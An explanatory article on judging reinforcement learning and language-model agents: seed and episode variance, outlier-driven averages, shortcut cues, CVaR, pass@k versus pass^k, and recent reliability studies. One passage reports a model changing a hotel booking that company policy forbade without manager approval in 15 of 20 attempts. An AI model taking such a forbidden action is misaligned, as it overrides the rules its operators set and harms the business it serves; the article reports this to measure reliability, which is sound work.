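# How to tell whether a reinforcement learning agent has learned its task or owes its score to outlier episodes

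## What does a high average reward show, and what does it leave open?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error in an environment such as a video game or a simulated road junction. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Researchers have used the method to play Atari games, race drones, steer balloons and fine-tune chatbots. They mostly judge a trained agent by its average reward, but very different agents can have the same average.

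Most of the vocabulary comes from one small game. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained agents on a seven-by-seven grid with some walls, a red ball and a green key. The agent has to pick up the ball; the key is a decoy. The agent observes only the five-by-five patch in front of it, and it can step forward, turn, or handle an object.

An *episode* is one attempt at the task. Here it ends when the agent picks up the ball or after 32 steps. The *return* is the total reward from one episode. The only reward is 1 − 0.9 × t/32 for picking up the ball at step t, so an agent that picks it up at step 8 has a return of 0.775, and one that picks it up at step 32 has a return of 0.1.

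The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. In this game, as in most current work, it is a neural network that turns the visible patch into a probability for each possible action. A *training run* is one complete training, here 200,000 steps of play on 64 maps, and produces one policy. The *seed* is the number used to generate the random choices in a run: the network's initial weights, the order of the maps, and the actions drawn during training. When Reveron-Fonseca repeated a run with the same seed, it produced a bit-for-bit identical policy. Changing the seed changes the policy, sometimes greatly.

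### How a score comes about

Researchers usually train a policy, freeze it, run it for some evaluation episodes and average the results. Reveron-Fonseca ran each trained policy once on each of 64 test maps not used in training and counted the successes. Researchers then usually repeat the whole procedure with other seeds and average over the runs. Wu's MIT lecture slides, *Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), give the typical number of runs as five or fewer, because training is expensive.

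Benchmarks with many tasks also average scores across tasks. Because a point in one game isn't worth the same as a point in another, researchers first rescale each score, commonly so that random play counts as 0 and a human tester's score as 1. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) says that researchers using the Atari benchmark, a collection of around 60 games, normally pool these human-normalised scores over games and seeds and rank algorithms by the result.

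In the ball game, agents whose network had a memory succeeded on 84% of the test maps, averaged over 30 runs, while random moves succeed on 14%. Luck does not explain a gap that large on unfamiliar maps, so the agents learned something from training. It is harder to say exactly what they learned, or how much of the 84% would be repeated on another try.

### Where luck enters

Luck can enter at each of the averages: over episodes, over training runs and over tasks.

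Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) point out in *Beyond Expected Return* that the same policy can yield different returns between attempts when the environment is noisy. Returns can also vary because many policies draw their actions at random. Reveron-Fonseca replayed the frozen policies on the same maps with fresh random draws. The averages hardly changed, but the scores of individual policies did, with a correlation between two replays of 0.81 for the agents with memory and 0.70 for those without. A yes-or-no verdict was less reliable than the scores. The study counted the task as "acquired" once an agent reached 75% success in two evaluations in a row, and replaying the saved policies changed that verdict for 8 of the 30 runs with memory.

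*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why training runs differ. The initial weights are random, and the agent's stream of experience depends on what it happens to do early on. The paper's first example is an agent that, in one run, learns to cross a maze in close to the fewest possible steps. A single run cannot show whether "we just got lucky".

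In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained 100 identically configured agents with PPO, a widely used algorithm, to swing up a pendulum. About 30% of the runs failed. At that rate, someone who trains three agents has a 34% chance (0.7 cubed) of seeing no failures. Agreement among a few runs is also weak evidence that more runs would give the same result. On two tasks in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, three runs happened to agree closely, but the next 17 did not match them.

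*Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) puts the luck of episodes and the luck of runs into one formula. With R training runs and S evaluation episodes for each:

variance of the average score = A/R + B/(R × S)

A is the variance between runs, or how widely the policies' true averages are spread. B is the variance between episodes of the same policy. The number of episodes, S, appears only under B, so raising it shrinks only that term. Suppose A is 100 and B is 400 (invented values). Five runs with ten episodes each give 20 + 8 = 28. Raising that to 100 episodes each gives 20 + 0.8 = 20.8, a small gain for ten times the testing. Dividing the same 500 episodes among 50 runs gives 2 + 0.8 = 2.8, but requires ten times as much training. The paper estimated both terms on its own control tasks and concluded that more evaluation episodes would bring only minor gains.

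Neither term covers the choice of tasks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed across several areas of machine learning that picking different benchmark tasks can change which method looks better. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by comparing ten algorithms on 57 control datasets and on thousands of random subsets of them. In 25% of the subsets with 10 datasets, about the size of some published evaluations, the top algorithm was different from the one in the full collection. With 20 datasets, the figure was 15%. These algorithms learn from recorded data instead of live play, so the exact rates may not carry over.

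Wu reports that a fixed timer for traffic signals came fifth of six methods on a standard benchmark but first on junctions modelled on Salt Lake City, ahead of every deep reinforcement learning method. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) found in *Can we hop in general?* that even variants of the same task, Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot, lead to drastically different judgements of the same algorithms.

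The maps in the ball game are a small example of this problem. Reveron-Fonseca calculated that estimating the memory-free agents' success on *new* maps to within five points would require more than the 64 test maps, no matter how many seeds were added.

### Would it repeat, and what earned it?

So far we have considered whether the score would repeat, but not what the policy's choices depend on. The *task concept* is the relation in the environment that the designers meant the policy to depend on, which in the ball game is the position of the red ball. A *shortcut* is a cue that correlates with success in training but is not the task concept, as when an agent playing Pong relies on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

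*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) formalizes the contrast between intended and shortcut policies for robots that follow instructions given in words. Let U be what the robot must see to carry out the task, T the instruction, and Z some irrelevant visual cue. The intended policy chooses its action from U and T, while the shortcut policy uses U and Z. In training, T and Z occur together (for example, the tablecloth is always blue when the robot is told to fetch the cup), so a policy can use Z in place of T.

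An agent can learn to rely on a superficial cue even when the cue doesn't always match the task. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studied language-model agents that learned by reinforcement when to call a tool. The agents learned to respond to superficial cues in the prompt instead of whether the tool was needed, and this habit largely disappeared only when the cue and the task went together less than about 80% of the time.

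An agent can score consistently without doing the intended task, or do the task and still score inconsistently. This table gives invented examples based on variations of the ball game.

| | The task concept earned the score | A shortcut earned the score |
|---|---|---|
| **The score repeats** | The agent heads for the red ball wherever it lies. Ten training runs all reach 93% to 96%. | Every map has the key right beside the ball. The agent heads for the key and grabs what lies next to it. Ten training runs all reach 93% to 96%. |
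| **The score does not repeat** | The agent heads for the ball wherever it lies, but its moves are so erratic that it often overshoots and runs out of time. It succeeds in 17 of 20 episodes, then in 10 of the next 20. | The agent follows the left-hand wall, where the ball usually lay in training. The ball is there in 17 of the first 20 test maps and in 6 of the next 20. |

A real policy may rely on both the ball and the key at once. Still, the top row shows why repetition cannot settle what produced a score. As long as the key lies beside the ball, an agent that follows the ball and an agent that follows the key make nearly the same moves and collect nearly the same returns, however many episodes are run. New seeds do not help either, because each new run trains on maps with the same coincidence and may well produce an agent that uses the same shortcut. Telling the two agents apart requires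 testing them on maps where the key has been moved away from the ball.

The scattered scores of the agent in the lower left are a good reason not to rely on it yet, but they are no evidence that it has failed to learn the goal of the game.

*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) describes a shortcut that appeared in two training runs with different seeds, so agreement between seeds was not a sign of sound learning in this case. Xu trained a model to answer questions about video clips, with a reward almost entirely for correct answers. To test whether the answers depended on the order of events, Xu shuffled the frames and counted how often the answer stayed the same. That share rose from 75–78% to about 91% within roughly a dozen training steps, and the second run followed almost the same curve. The evidence is limited because it comes from two runs of one model, and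 shuffling is a crude test of whether a model uses the video (most answers survived it before the rise).

In the ball game, agents with memory beat those without by 25 percentage points, leading on 29 of 30 seeds and tying on the last. The gap is clearly repeatable, but most of memory's apparent benefit came from knowing how many steps had been played, in a game where the reward shrinks with every step, rather than from remembering where things are. Reveron-Fonseca showed this by training a new set of agents, including a memory-free network that received the step count as an extra input. On 64 fresh maps, that network reached 91.7%, compared with 95.0% for the network with memory and 65.1% for a memory-free network of the same size without the step count.

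The agents did fetch the ball, so this is not strictly a shortcut, but the explanation of the gap was wrong. Adding one input revealed the error, which running 30 seeds had not. This evidence comes from a single task with tiny networks.

### A good policy or a good algorithm

"This agent scores 84%" can describe either a single trained agent or the algorithm that trained it. Castro defines an algorithm as a process that takes in an environment and produces a policy. Patterson and colleagues compare the trained agent to one rat in a maze and the algorithm to the rat's subspecies. The comparison holds only if all the algorithm's settings, such as the learning rate, are fixed, because changing them is like switching to another subspecies. Just as watching one rat for a long time isn't enough to describe its subspecies, testing one trained agent for a long time isn't enough to describe the algorithm.

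The claim that a policy is good is about one set of weights, and the evidence for it is many episodes of that policy under the conditions where it will be used. Failures in other training runs don't count against it. A team can train twenty policies and be right to use the best one, provided it does well again in fresh episodes after being picked.

Anyone who claims that an algorithm is good is predicting how future training runs will turn out, so each training run counts as one piece of evidence. Ten thousand episodes from one policy are still a sample of one, and the team would have to report all twenty runs to support the claim. With PPO on the pendulum, a policy from a successful run may be excellent even though the algorithm fails in about three runs out of ten.

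In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) trained each algorithm 30 times per task on simulated robots and ran each finished policy for 30 evaluation rounds. They reported the spread across training runs separately from the spread across rounds of a fixed policy. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance, but their finished policies were relatively unsteady from round to round, so an algorithm can deserve a high rank and still produce an unsteady policy.

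Claiming that one algorithm is the best of several requires far more evidence. *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a rigorous benchmark could need 1,000 seeds or more to identify the top algorithm, unless that algorithm wins on every task. The paper advises researchers to soften their ranking claims and present the results as demonstrations of possible outcomes.

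The difference between a policy and the algorithm that trained it also matters when testing for shortcuts. If a policy still fetches the ball after someone moves the key away from it, that result applies only to that policy. Another policy, trained by the same algorithm with a different random seed, may be following the key.

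## Can a few outlier episodes carry a high score?

A few outlier episodes can produce a high average score, even when there is only one policy and nobody has selected its best results. In an invented example, agent A gets a return of 10 in 95 of every 100 episodes and 1,000 in the other 5, while agent B gets 50 every time. A's mean return is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 59.5, so A ranks above B by mean return, although B does better in 95 of every 100 episodes. A's median return, the middle value when its returns are sorted, is only 10.

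The mean of 59.5 is correct, and A does collect more than B over a million episodes, but a short test can't recover that mean. Ten episodes have about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of containing no jackpot, in which case A's measured mean is exactly 10. They have a 32% chance of containing one jackpot, which raises the measured mean to 109. A ten-episode test therefore makes A's score look either a fifth of B's or at least twice B's.

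A hundred episodes are still too few to rank A and B reliably. The standard error, which measures how far a computed average typically lies from the true one, is the standard deviation of the returns divided by the square root of the number of episodes. A's standard deviation is 990 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 216, so its standard error over 100 episodes is about 21.6, more than twice the gap of 9.5 between A and B. In 44% of 100-episode tests, A gets four or fewer jackpots and finishes below B. The gap reaches twice the standard error only after about 2,000 episodes.

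A tester also doesn't know the standard deviation of 216 in advance and has to estimate it from the same episodes. In the 60% of ten-episode tests without a jackpot, all ten returns are 10, so the estimated standard error is zero and A looks perfectly steady.

The earlier finding that extra evaluation episodes bring only minor gains came from particular control tasks and doesn't apply to rewards like A's. With five training runs and ten episodes per run, random variation between episodes alone would give the average a standard error of about 30.

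### Lucky episodes during training

Outlier episodes also affect what the agent learns. PPO and many other algorithms are policy-gradient methods: they play a batch of episodes and then shift the network's weights so that the actions from better episodes become more probable. In the simplest version, the shift after N episodes is proportional to

(1/N) × Σ (Rᵢ − b) × ∇ log π(τᵢ)

Rᵢ is the return of episode i, and b is a reference return, the *baseline*. Moving the weights in the direction given by the last factor makes the actions of episode i more probable. Episodes with returns above the baseline push the policy towards the actions the agent took in them, and episodes with returns below it push the policy away from those actions. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) explains that a baseline changes how noisy the update is but not its expected value.

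Suppose A plays a batch of 20 episodes with one jackpot, and b is the batch mean, 59.5. Each of the 19 ordinary episodes gets a weight of 10 − 59.5 = −49.5, for a total of −940.5. The jackpot gets 1,000 − 59.5 = +940.5, as much in magnitude as the other 19 together. Deviations from a mean always add up to zero, so when only one episode is above the mean, its weight is as large as the combined weight of all the episodes below it.

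After an episode with an unusually high reward, the update strengthens everything the agent did in that episode. The designers want this when the agent earned the reward by doing something clever, but it also happens when the reward came from chance in the environment. In that case, the update strengthens even irrelevant actions, such as two pointless left turns at the start.

The update is nevertheless unbiased, meaning that its average over all the batches the policy might have produced points in the direction that truly raises the expected return. Pointless left turns are about as common in ordinary episodes as in jackpot episodes, so over many batches the pushes for and against them cancel. (Strictly, a batch mean that includes the episode's own return shrinks the average update by one twentieth here, without changing its direction.)

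But the agent learns from the batches it samples. About 36% of A's 20-episode batches contain no jackpot, so every return equals the baseline and the weights don't change. In most of the other batches, one or two jackpot episodes dominate the update. *Trajectory-wise Control Variates for Variance Reduction in Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) notes that in the worst case the variance of the update grows exponentially with episode length, and that averaging it away would take an enormous number of episodes per update.

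Extreme values also occur in real training, but they aren't always high. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) found that PPO's updates became more heavy-tailed (more prone to extreme values) as training went on. The paper linked this to the *advantages*, the algorithm's estimates of how much better an action turned out than expected. Only the negative advantages were heavy-tailed, so the outliers in those experiments were mostly actions that turned out much worse than expected.

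The training curve is poor evidence of whether a gain outlasts the lucky episode. If it plots the average of the last 100 episodes, one jackpot raises it by 9.9 points for exactly 100 episodes and then drops out. A better test is to save the policy from just before and just after the jump, freeze both, and run each on fresh episodes with the same set of starting states. If the agent learned something useful, the later policy should hit the jackpot more often or do better in ordinary episodes. Each policy needs about 220 fresh episodes for a rise in the jackpot rate from 5% to 10% to reach twice its standard error. Repeating the update from the earlier policy without the lucky episode would also show how much of the change depended on that episode.

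Simply rerunning an evaluation can show that a lead is unreliable. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration of a coding agent beat another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, and much of the gap came from a single task on which it led by 0.300. The author reran the family three times with each configuration and concluded that the original result couldn't support a claim that one configuration was better.

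### What to report besides the mean

Agent C has the opposite problem, which makes it useful for comparing the alternatives. It collects 100 in 95 of every 100 episodes and loses 900 in the other 5.

| | A (rare jackpots) | B (steady) | C (rare disasters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 59.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Median | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Mean of the worst 10% of episodes | 10 | 50 | −400 |
| Share of episodes with a return of 40 or more | 5% | 100% | 95% |
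| Median absolute deviation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 94 | 0 | 95 |

The median ranks A low but C first, because it doesn't depend on how bad C's disastrous episodes are. C could lose a million points in each of them and its median would still be 100.

The *mean of the worst fraction* is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. It is the average of the worst 10% of returns, or of whatever fraction matters. Half of C's worst tenth are disasters and half are ordinary episodes, so its CVaR is −400. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, trace the measure to finance and recommend reporting it, along with the worst case, for language-model agents. They had eight models download records page by page from a mock trade-data service that injected faults and duplicates. GPT-4o came fifth by mean score, but its worst score was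 0.00 out of 1, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787.

CVaR excludes A's jackpots, which is fine if only the bad episodes matter. The bigger problem is that it needs many episodes, because it discards most of them. A 20-episode test of C has a 36% chance of containing no disaster, in which case C's measured CVaR is a perfect 100.

The *share of episodes above a threshold* is easy to explain, and for tasks that an agent either completes or doesn't, it is the success rate. For other tasks, someone has to choose the threshold, and the choice can reverse the ranking. B beats A by 100% to 5% at a threshold of 40, but loses by 0% to 5% at a threshold of 60. The choice may matter less in practice. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, counts a task as passed at a score of 0.75 and ranks models by the tasks they pass in all three trials. Thresholds of 0.70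 and 0.80 produced nearly the same ranking (Kendall correlations of 0.89 and 0.93, where 1 means an identical order), and a threshold of 0.60 gave a correlation of 0.80.

Flageat and colleagues wanted a single score that takes both the mean and the spread into account. Their example is a robot that cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest, about once a week. Another robot has the same mean return but cooks a decent breakfast every day, and most owners would prefer it. The paper defines *policy reproducibility* as the spread of one policy's returns over repeated episodes, and measures it by a quantity called MAD. The introduction spells this out as "mean absolute deviation", but the formula is for the *median* absolute deviation: take each return's distance from the median return, then take the median of those distances. The combined score is

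lower confidence bound = mean return − α × MAD

The user picks α according to how much unsteadiness matters, and α = 0 gives back the ordinary mean.

The researchers chose the median version because a few odd episodes can't distort it, but that is a problem when judging an agent like A. More than half of A's returns equal its median, so its MAD is 0, its lower confidence bound is 59.5 whatever the value of α, and it still beats B. Even the egg-burning robot would have a MAD of 0 if all its good breakfasts earned the same reward. The mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the mean, does reflect the extremes. It is 94 for A, which with α = 1 gives a bound of about −35, far below B's 50. The median version is better suited to agents whose ordinary episodes vary a lot.

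The choice of α can also change which algorithm ranks first. In the paper's experiments, each algorithm trained ten policies, and each policy played 256 episodes. On a simulated four-legged robot with noise in its movements, SAC had a mean return of 6,752 and a MAD of 119. Evolution strategies, which tries random changes to the policy's weights and moves towards those that score well, had a mean of 4,349 and a MAD of 0.87. With α = 2,000, the paper's lower confidence bound puts evolution strategies far ahead. But SAC's MAD is less than 2% of its mean, and by these figures SAC would lead for any α below about 20. Anyone who reports such a bound should also report the mean and the spread separately.

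### When the outlier is the important part

Outliers are still evidence of how an agent behaves, so they shouldn't be discarded as noise. Removing C's disasters would make it look like the best of the three agents, when it may be the one that nobody should use. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because, if an agent behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%, averaging would hide the catastrophe. They report safety separately and treat any deterioration as a hard constraint.

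Rare successes can matter just as much. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) evaluates language-model agents by their best attempt at improving machine-learning methods for scientific problems. On one benchmark, PFDelta, the large gains depended on a non-obvious reformulation of the training objective, which the agent found in only two of four attempts. On another, Mars-Bench, the gain came mainly from a stronger underlying network and appeared in every attempt. The PFDelta result is still useful because, once the agent has written down the new objective, other people can use it without the agent having to rediscover it.

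Judging an agent by its best attempt makes sense when someone can recognise the good attempt and the failures do little harm. Neither condition holds for a kitchen robot, because it can't undo what it does on the first try.

A simple first check of whether A's jackpots come from anything it learned is to run an untrained or random policy in the same environment. If that policy also gets 1,000 in about 5% of episodes, training doesn't explain A's jackpots. If it never does, the next step is to replay the starting states of the jackpot episodes many times with fresh random draws. If jackpots recur from a few particular starting states, A can do something there that it can't do elsewhere, and its average depends on how often the test includes those states. If jackpots occur at the same low rate from every starting state, that suggests they depend on chance during the episode, though A may still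 have learned to reach situations where a jackpot is more likely. The explanation tools discussed later address what A was responding to in those episodes.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Language-model agents often get only a pass or a fail for each attempt, so they have no jackpots in the sense of A's 1,000. But a few lucky passes can have a similar effect, depending on how evaluators count them. Two measures sit at opposite ends. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. With a success probability of p on each attempt,

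pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

and a benchmark averages these values over its tasks. With k = 1, both are just the success rate.

Two agents can both average 70% but have different pass^8 scores. An even agent solves every task 70% of the time, so its pass^8 is 0.7 to the power of 8, or about 6%. A split agent always solves half the tasks and solves the other half 40% of the time. Its pass^8 is about 50%, nearly all of it from the tasks it always solves. Both agents score over 99% on pass@8.

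An average success rate is therefore not enough to calculate pass^8. Raising 70% to the eighth power would give 6% for both agents. Evaluators have to repeat each task and count its successes separately. If an agent passes c of n attempts at a task, the standard estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only passes. With five passes in six attempts, there are 15 ways to choose four attempts, and 5 of them contain only passes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Calculating (5/6)^4 instead gives 48%, and this shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average.

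The choice between the two measures can reverse a ranking. *Bank-World* (2026) gave agents 25 banking tasks and eight attempts at each. In one setting, a Gemini model passed 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times, while a Claude Opus model passed 17 at least once and 6 all eight times. Gemini therefore led on pass@8 by 76% to 68%, a difference of only two tasks, and Opus led on pass^8 by 24% to 0%.

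Both formulas assume that attempts at the same task with the same setup are independent and equally likely to succeed, though some tasks can be harder than others. *Bank-World* states that without this assumption, pass^k can't be read as the probability that k fresh attempts would all succeed. The assumption fails if one attempt changes database records that the next attempt uses, or if the agent remembers earlier attempts. Shared server conditions can also violate it, since eight attempts made in one quiet evening may have more similar results than eight spread over a month.

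As with the maps in the ball game, repetition doesn't make up for having too few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive a formula of the same form as the earlier one for training runs and episodes. With M tasks and N attempts at each,

variance of the average success rate = (T + W/N) / M

T is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and W is the average variance of a single attempt. The even agent has T = 0 and W = 0.21, and the split agent has T = 0.09 and W = 0.12. With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, both agents have a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Twenty attempts at each task reduce this to 1.0 for the even agent but only to 3.1 for the split agent, because its average still depends on which tasks were chosen. These standard errors apply to predictions about new tasks of the same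 kind. Anyone who cares only about these 100 tasks can ignore T.

### How consistent are current agents?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out another 24 τ-bench tasks in which other researchers had found errors. Each model attempted each task five times. The team set the temperature to zero where possible, to reduce randomness in the models' choice of words.

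Their measure of *outcome consistency* is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. It is 1 if an agent always or never solves each task, and close to 0 if it solves each task about half the time. If p were the true success rate, the even agent would score 0.16 and the split agent 0.52. With only five attempts, the measured values are higher on average. An agent with a true success rate of 50% on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0. An agent that fails every attempt also scores 1, so the measure means little without the success rate.

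Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Success rates climbed steadily over 24 months of releases, but the overall reliability score, which also covers coping with reworded instructions, among other things, improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to do a task. The study covers only two benchmarks, one of them with just 26 tasks, and one way of turning each model into an agent. The temperature setting may also make the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

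A single attempt can be misleading on longer tasks. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had coding agents find and operate specialist scientific models, for example to estimate the redshift of galaxies from images. They varied how much information the agent got, whether it reasoned in writing, how firmly the prompt asked it to check its work, its time limit, and which of three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model it used. They ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times on each of four tasks, for a total of 8,640 attempts. In 42% of the pairings of configuration and task, the agent finished in some attempts and ran out of time in others.

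On the three tasks where the specialist model was better than the language model alone, repeating the same configuration accounted for 53.9% of the variance in scores, and differences between configurations accounted for the other 46.1%. These figures exclude attempts that barely beat a trivial answer. With those included, repetition accounted for about 61%. The researchers recommend around five attempts per configuration, which is reasonable because averaging five attempts cuts the variance from repetition to a fifth. Differences between configurations then make up about 81% of the variance. The share from repetition depends on how different the configurations are, and it would be much larger in a comparison of five similar prompts.

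The best models are far steadier on short, easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions form 136 families of four variants, and each model answered each question six times without tools. The strictest measure, family pass^4, is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total.

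| | One try | Same question, 4 of 4 | Whole family, 16 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% on whole families. Much of that drop comes from multiplying probabilities, since a family fails if any one of its 16 answers is wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores for one try and for four out of four are almost equal, so it rarely gets a question right on one try and wrong on another. It loses families mainly because it keeps getting one particular variant wrong. Flash-Lite often gets a question right on one try and wrong on the next. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times and half from questions that it got right only some of the time.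 Repeating the same questions would expose the intermittent errors, but only new variants expose the consistent ones.

The absolute numbers are a poor measure of performance on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. Individual human testers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly.

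Business tasks with many steps produce much wider gaps. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts at each. A program checked whether each attempt left the correct records. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.5%, and passed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. An even agent with the same average would almost never pass a task 20 times in a row, so Opus 5 is much closer to the split agent. It succeeds consistently on about half the tasks and fails sometimes or always on the rest. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B averaged 51.7% and solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9% every time.

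Reinforcement learning can reduce such a gap. In one of the tasks, a traveller asks to switch a $1,450 booking to a cheaper room, which company policy forbids without a manager's approval. According to *ThinkingBox* (2026), a follow-up post from the Microsoft team behind the benchmark, Qwen3.8-27B made the change anyway in 15 of 20 attempts. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, it left the booking alone all 20 times. Of the benchmark's 507 tasks, the number it passed on every attempt rose from 38 to 107 (the starting figure is somewhat lower than the paper's 10.9% implies). With 20 attempts at each task, a few lucky episodes can't explain that rise. But the post describes a single trained model, and a second training run might have gained more or less.

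## How much of a result depends on the training run, and how many runs are enough?

The effect of chance on a training run varies widely between settings. In one recent experiment with language-model agents, three runs of the same method finished within about two percentage points of each other. In another, five runs of the same update scored from 0% to 86%. How many runs are enough to support a claim depends on this spread and on the size of the difference to be detected.

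### Why identical runs diverge

Training runs can differ more in reinforcement learning than in most machine learning, where every run trains on the same examples, because a reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data. In the ball game, an agent that reaches the ball by chance in its first few episodes receives rewards that make it more likely to go there again, so its next batch contains more successes to learn from. An agent that misses the ball early on receives only zero rewards, and its next batch may be just as uninformative. Small differences in the initial weights or the first few random moves can therefore grow during training.

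Tanaka and Mahmood trained image-recognition networks many times and compared the spread of their scores with that of reinforcement learning agents. The middle 90% of the image-recognition runs spanned at most 5% of the scoring scale, while the average for PPO on simulated control tasks was 29%. The comparison is loose because recognising images and controlling robots differ in more than where the data come from.

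Fixing the seed doesn't always make a run repeatable. It did in the ball game, but the networks there were tiny. Large models train on graphics processors, which add up many numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can change from run to run. That changes the rounding in the last decimal places, which can change which action the agent picks. Everything the agent sees afterwards may then be different.

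Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) made this problem widely known in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves were so different that anyone who thought they came from two algorithms would have concluded that one was better. A statistical test gave p = 0.0016, where p is the chance of a gap at least that large if both groups came from the same source.

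One striking split shows that this can happen, but not how often. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) estimated the rate by repeatedly drawing pairs of groups from 42 runs of a single algorithm, DDPG. With five runs in each group, Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, found a false "significant" difference somewhat more often than the 5% it is supposed to allow. A test based on bootstrap confidence intervals, which resample the observed scores, did so about 10% of the time. The bigger problem with small groups is that they miss real differences.

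### What a hundred runs look like

Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO and another popular algorithm, SAC, 100 times each on 59 control tasks. A PPO run lasted 10 million steps and a SAC run 1 million. They scored each run by its average return over all its training episodes, so a run whose agent learned late scored lower than one whose agent learned early, even if both agents ended up equally good.

Some of the score distributions looked roughly like a bell curve, while others had a long tail on one side or two separate peaks. A standard test found a significant departure from a bell curve in about 68% of cases, and it may have missed departures in some of the rest.

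The usual summary, the mean plus or minus the standard deviation, works poorly for such scores. Suppose that in a simplified version of the pendulum task, 70 of 100 runs score 800 out of 1,000 and the other 30 score 0. The mean is 560, which is far from the score of any run. The standard deviation is 367, so the range is 193 to 927, which leaves out every failed run.

Tanaka and Mahmood propose a range based on percentiles instead:

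min-max IPR-90 = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (highest score − lowest score)

The denominator is the range of the task's scoring scale if its limits are known, and otherwise the range of scores observed across all the paper's experiments. In the simplified example, the result is (800 − 0)/1,000, or 80%. The measure ignores the most extreme 5% of runs at each end, so one freak run can't distort it, but a failure rate of 30% still affects the result.

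The averages were 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC, 18% for TD-MPC2 and 12% for TD-MPC. The last two learn a model of the environment and use it to plan ahead. These averages cover only the 21 of 48 tasks on which every algorithm's 95th-percentile run scored at least 200 out of 1,000 points. The restriction is necessary because an algorithm that fails every time has a range near zero, which looks like reliability. The range therefore needs to appear next to the median.

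One agent can be clearly better than another even when both vary a lot between runs. On five Atari games, DQN and its successor Rainbow both had wide ranges of scores, but a nearly worst-case Rainbow run usually beat a nearly best-case DQN run. Rainbow's 5th-percentile score averaged 49% of the scale, while DQN's 95th-percentile score averaged 28%.

The spread also depends partly on the algorithm's design. Normalisation techniques, which rescale the signals inside the network, narrowed PPO's range on many tasks but mostly left SAC's unchanged.

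Percentiles are hard to estimate from a handful of runs, however. Patterson and colleagues describe a task called PuddleWorld on which about 5% of DQN runs end very badly. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of those failures, and the average then looks both too high and too certain. If a fraction f of runs fail, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is

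n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

This gives 9 runs for a failure rate of 30% and 59 runs for a failure rate of 5%. Patterson and colleagues recommend *tolerance intervals*, which start from a percentile range and widen it when there are few runs. Tanaka and Mahmood consider the intervals rigorous but harder to interpret.

### Why a narrow confidence interval doesn't mean that runs are alike

Run-to-run variation is the spread of scores across identically configured runs. The standard error measures the uncertainty in the average of those scores. Adding runs reduces the standard error but not the variation.

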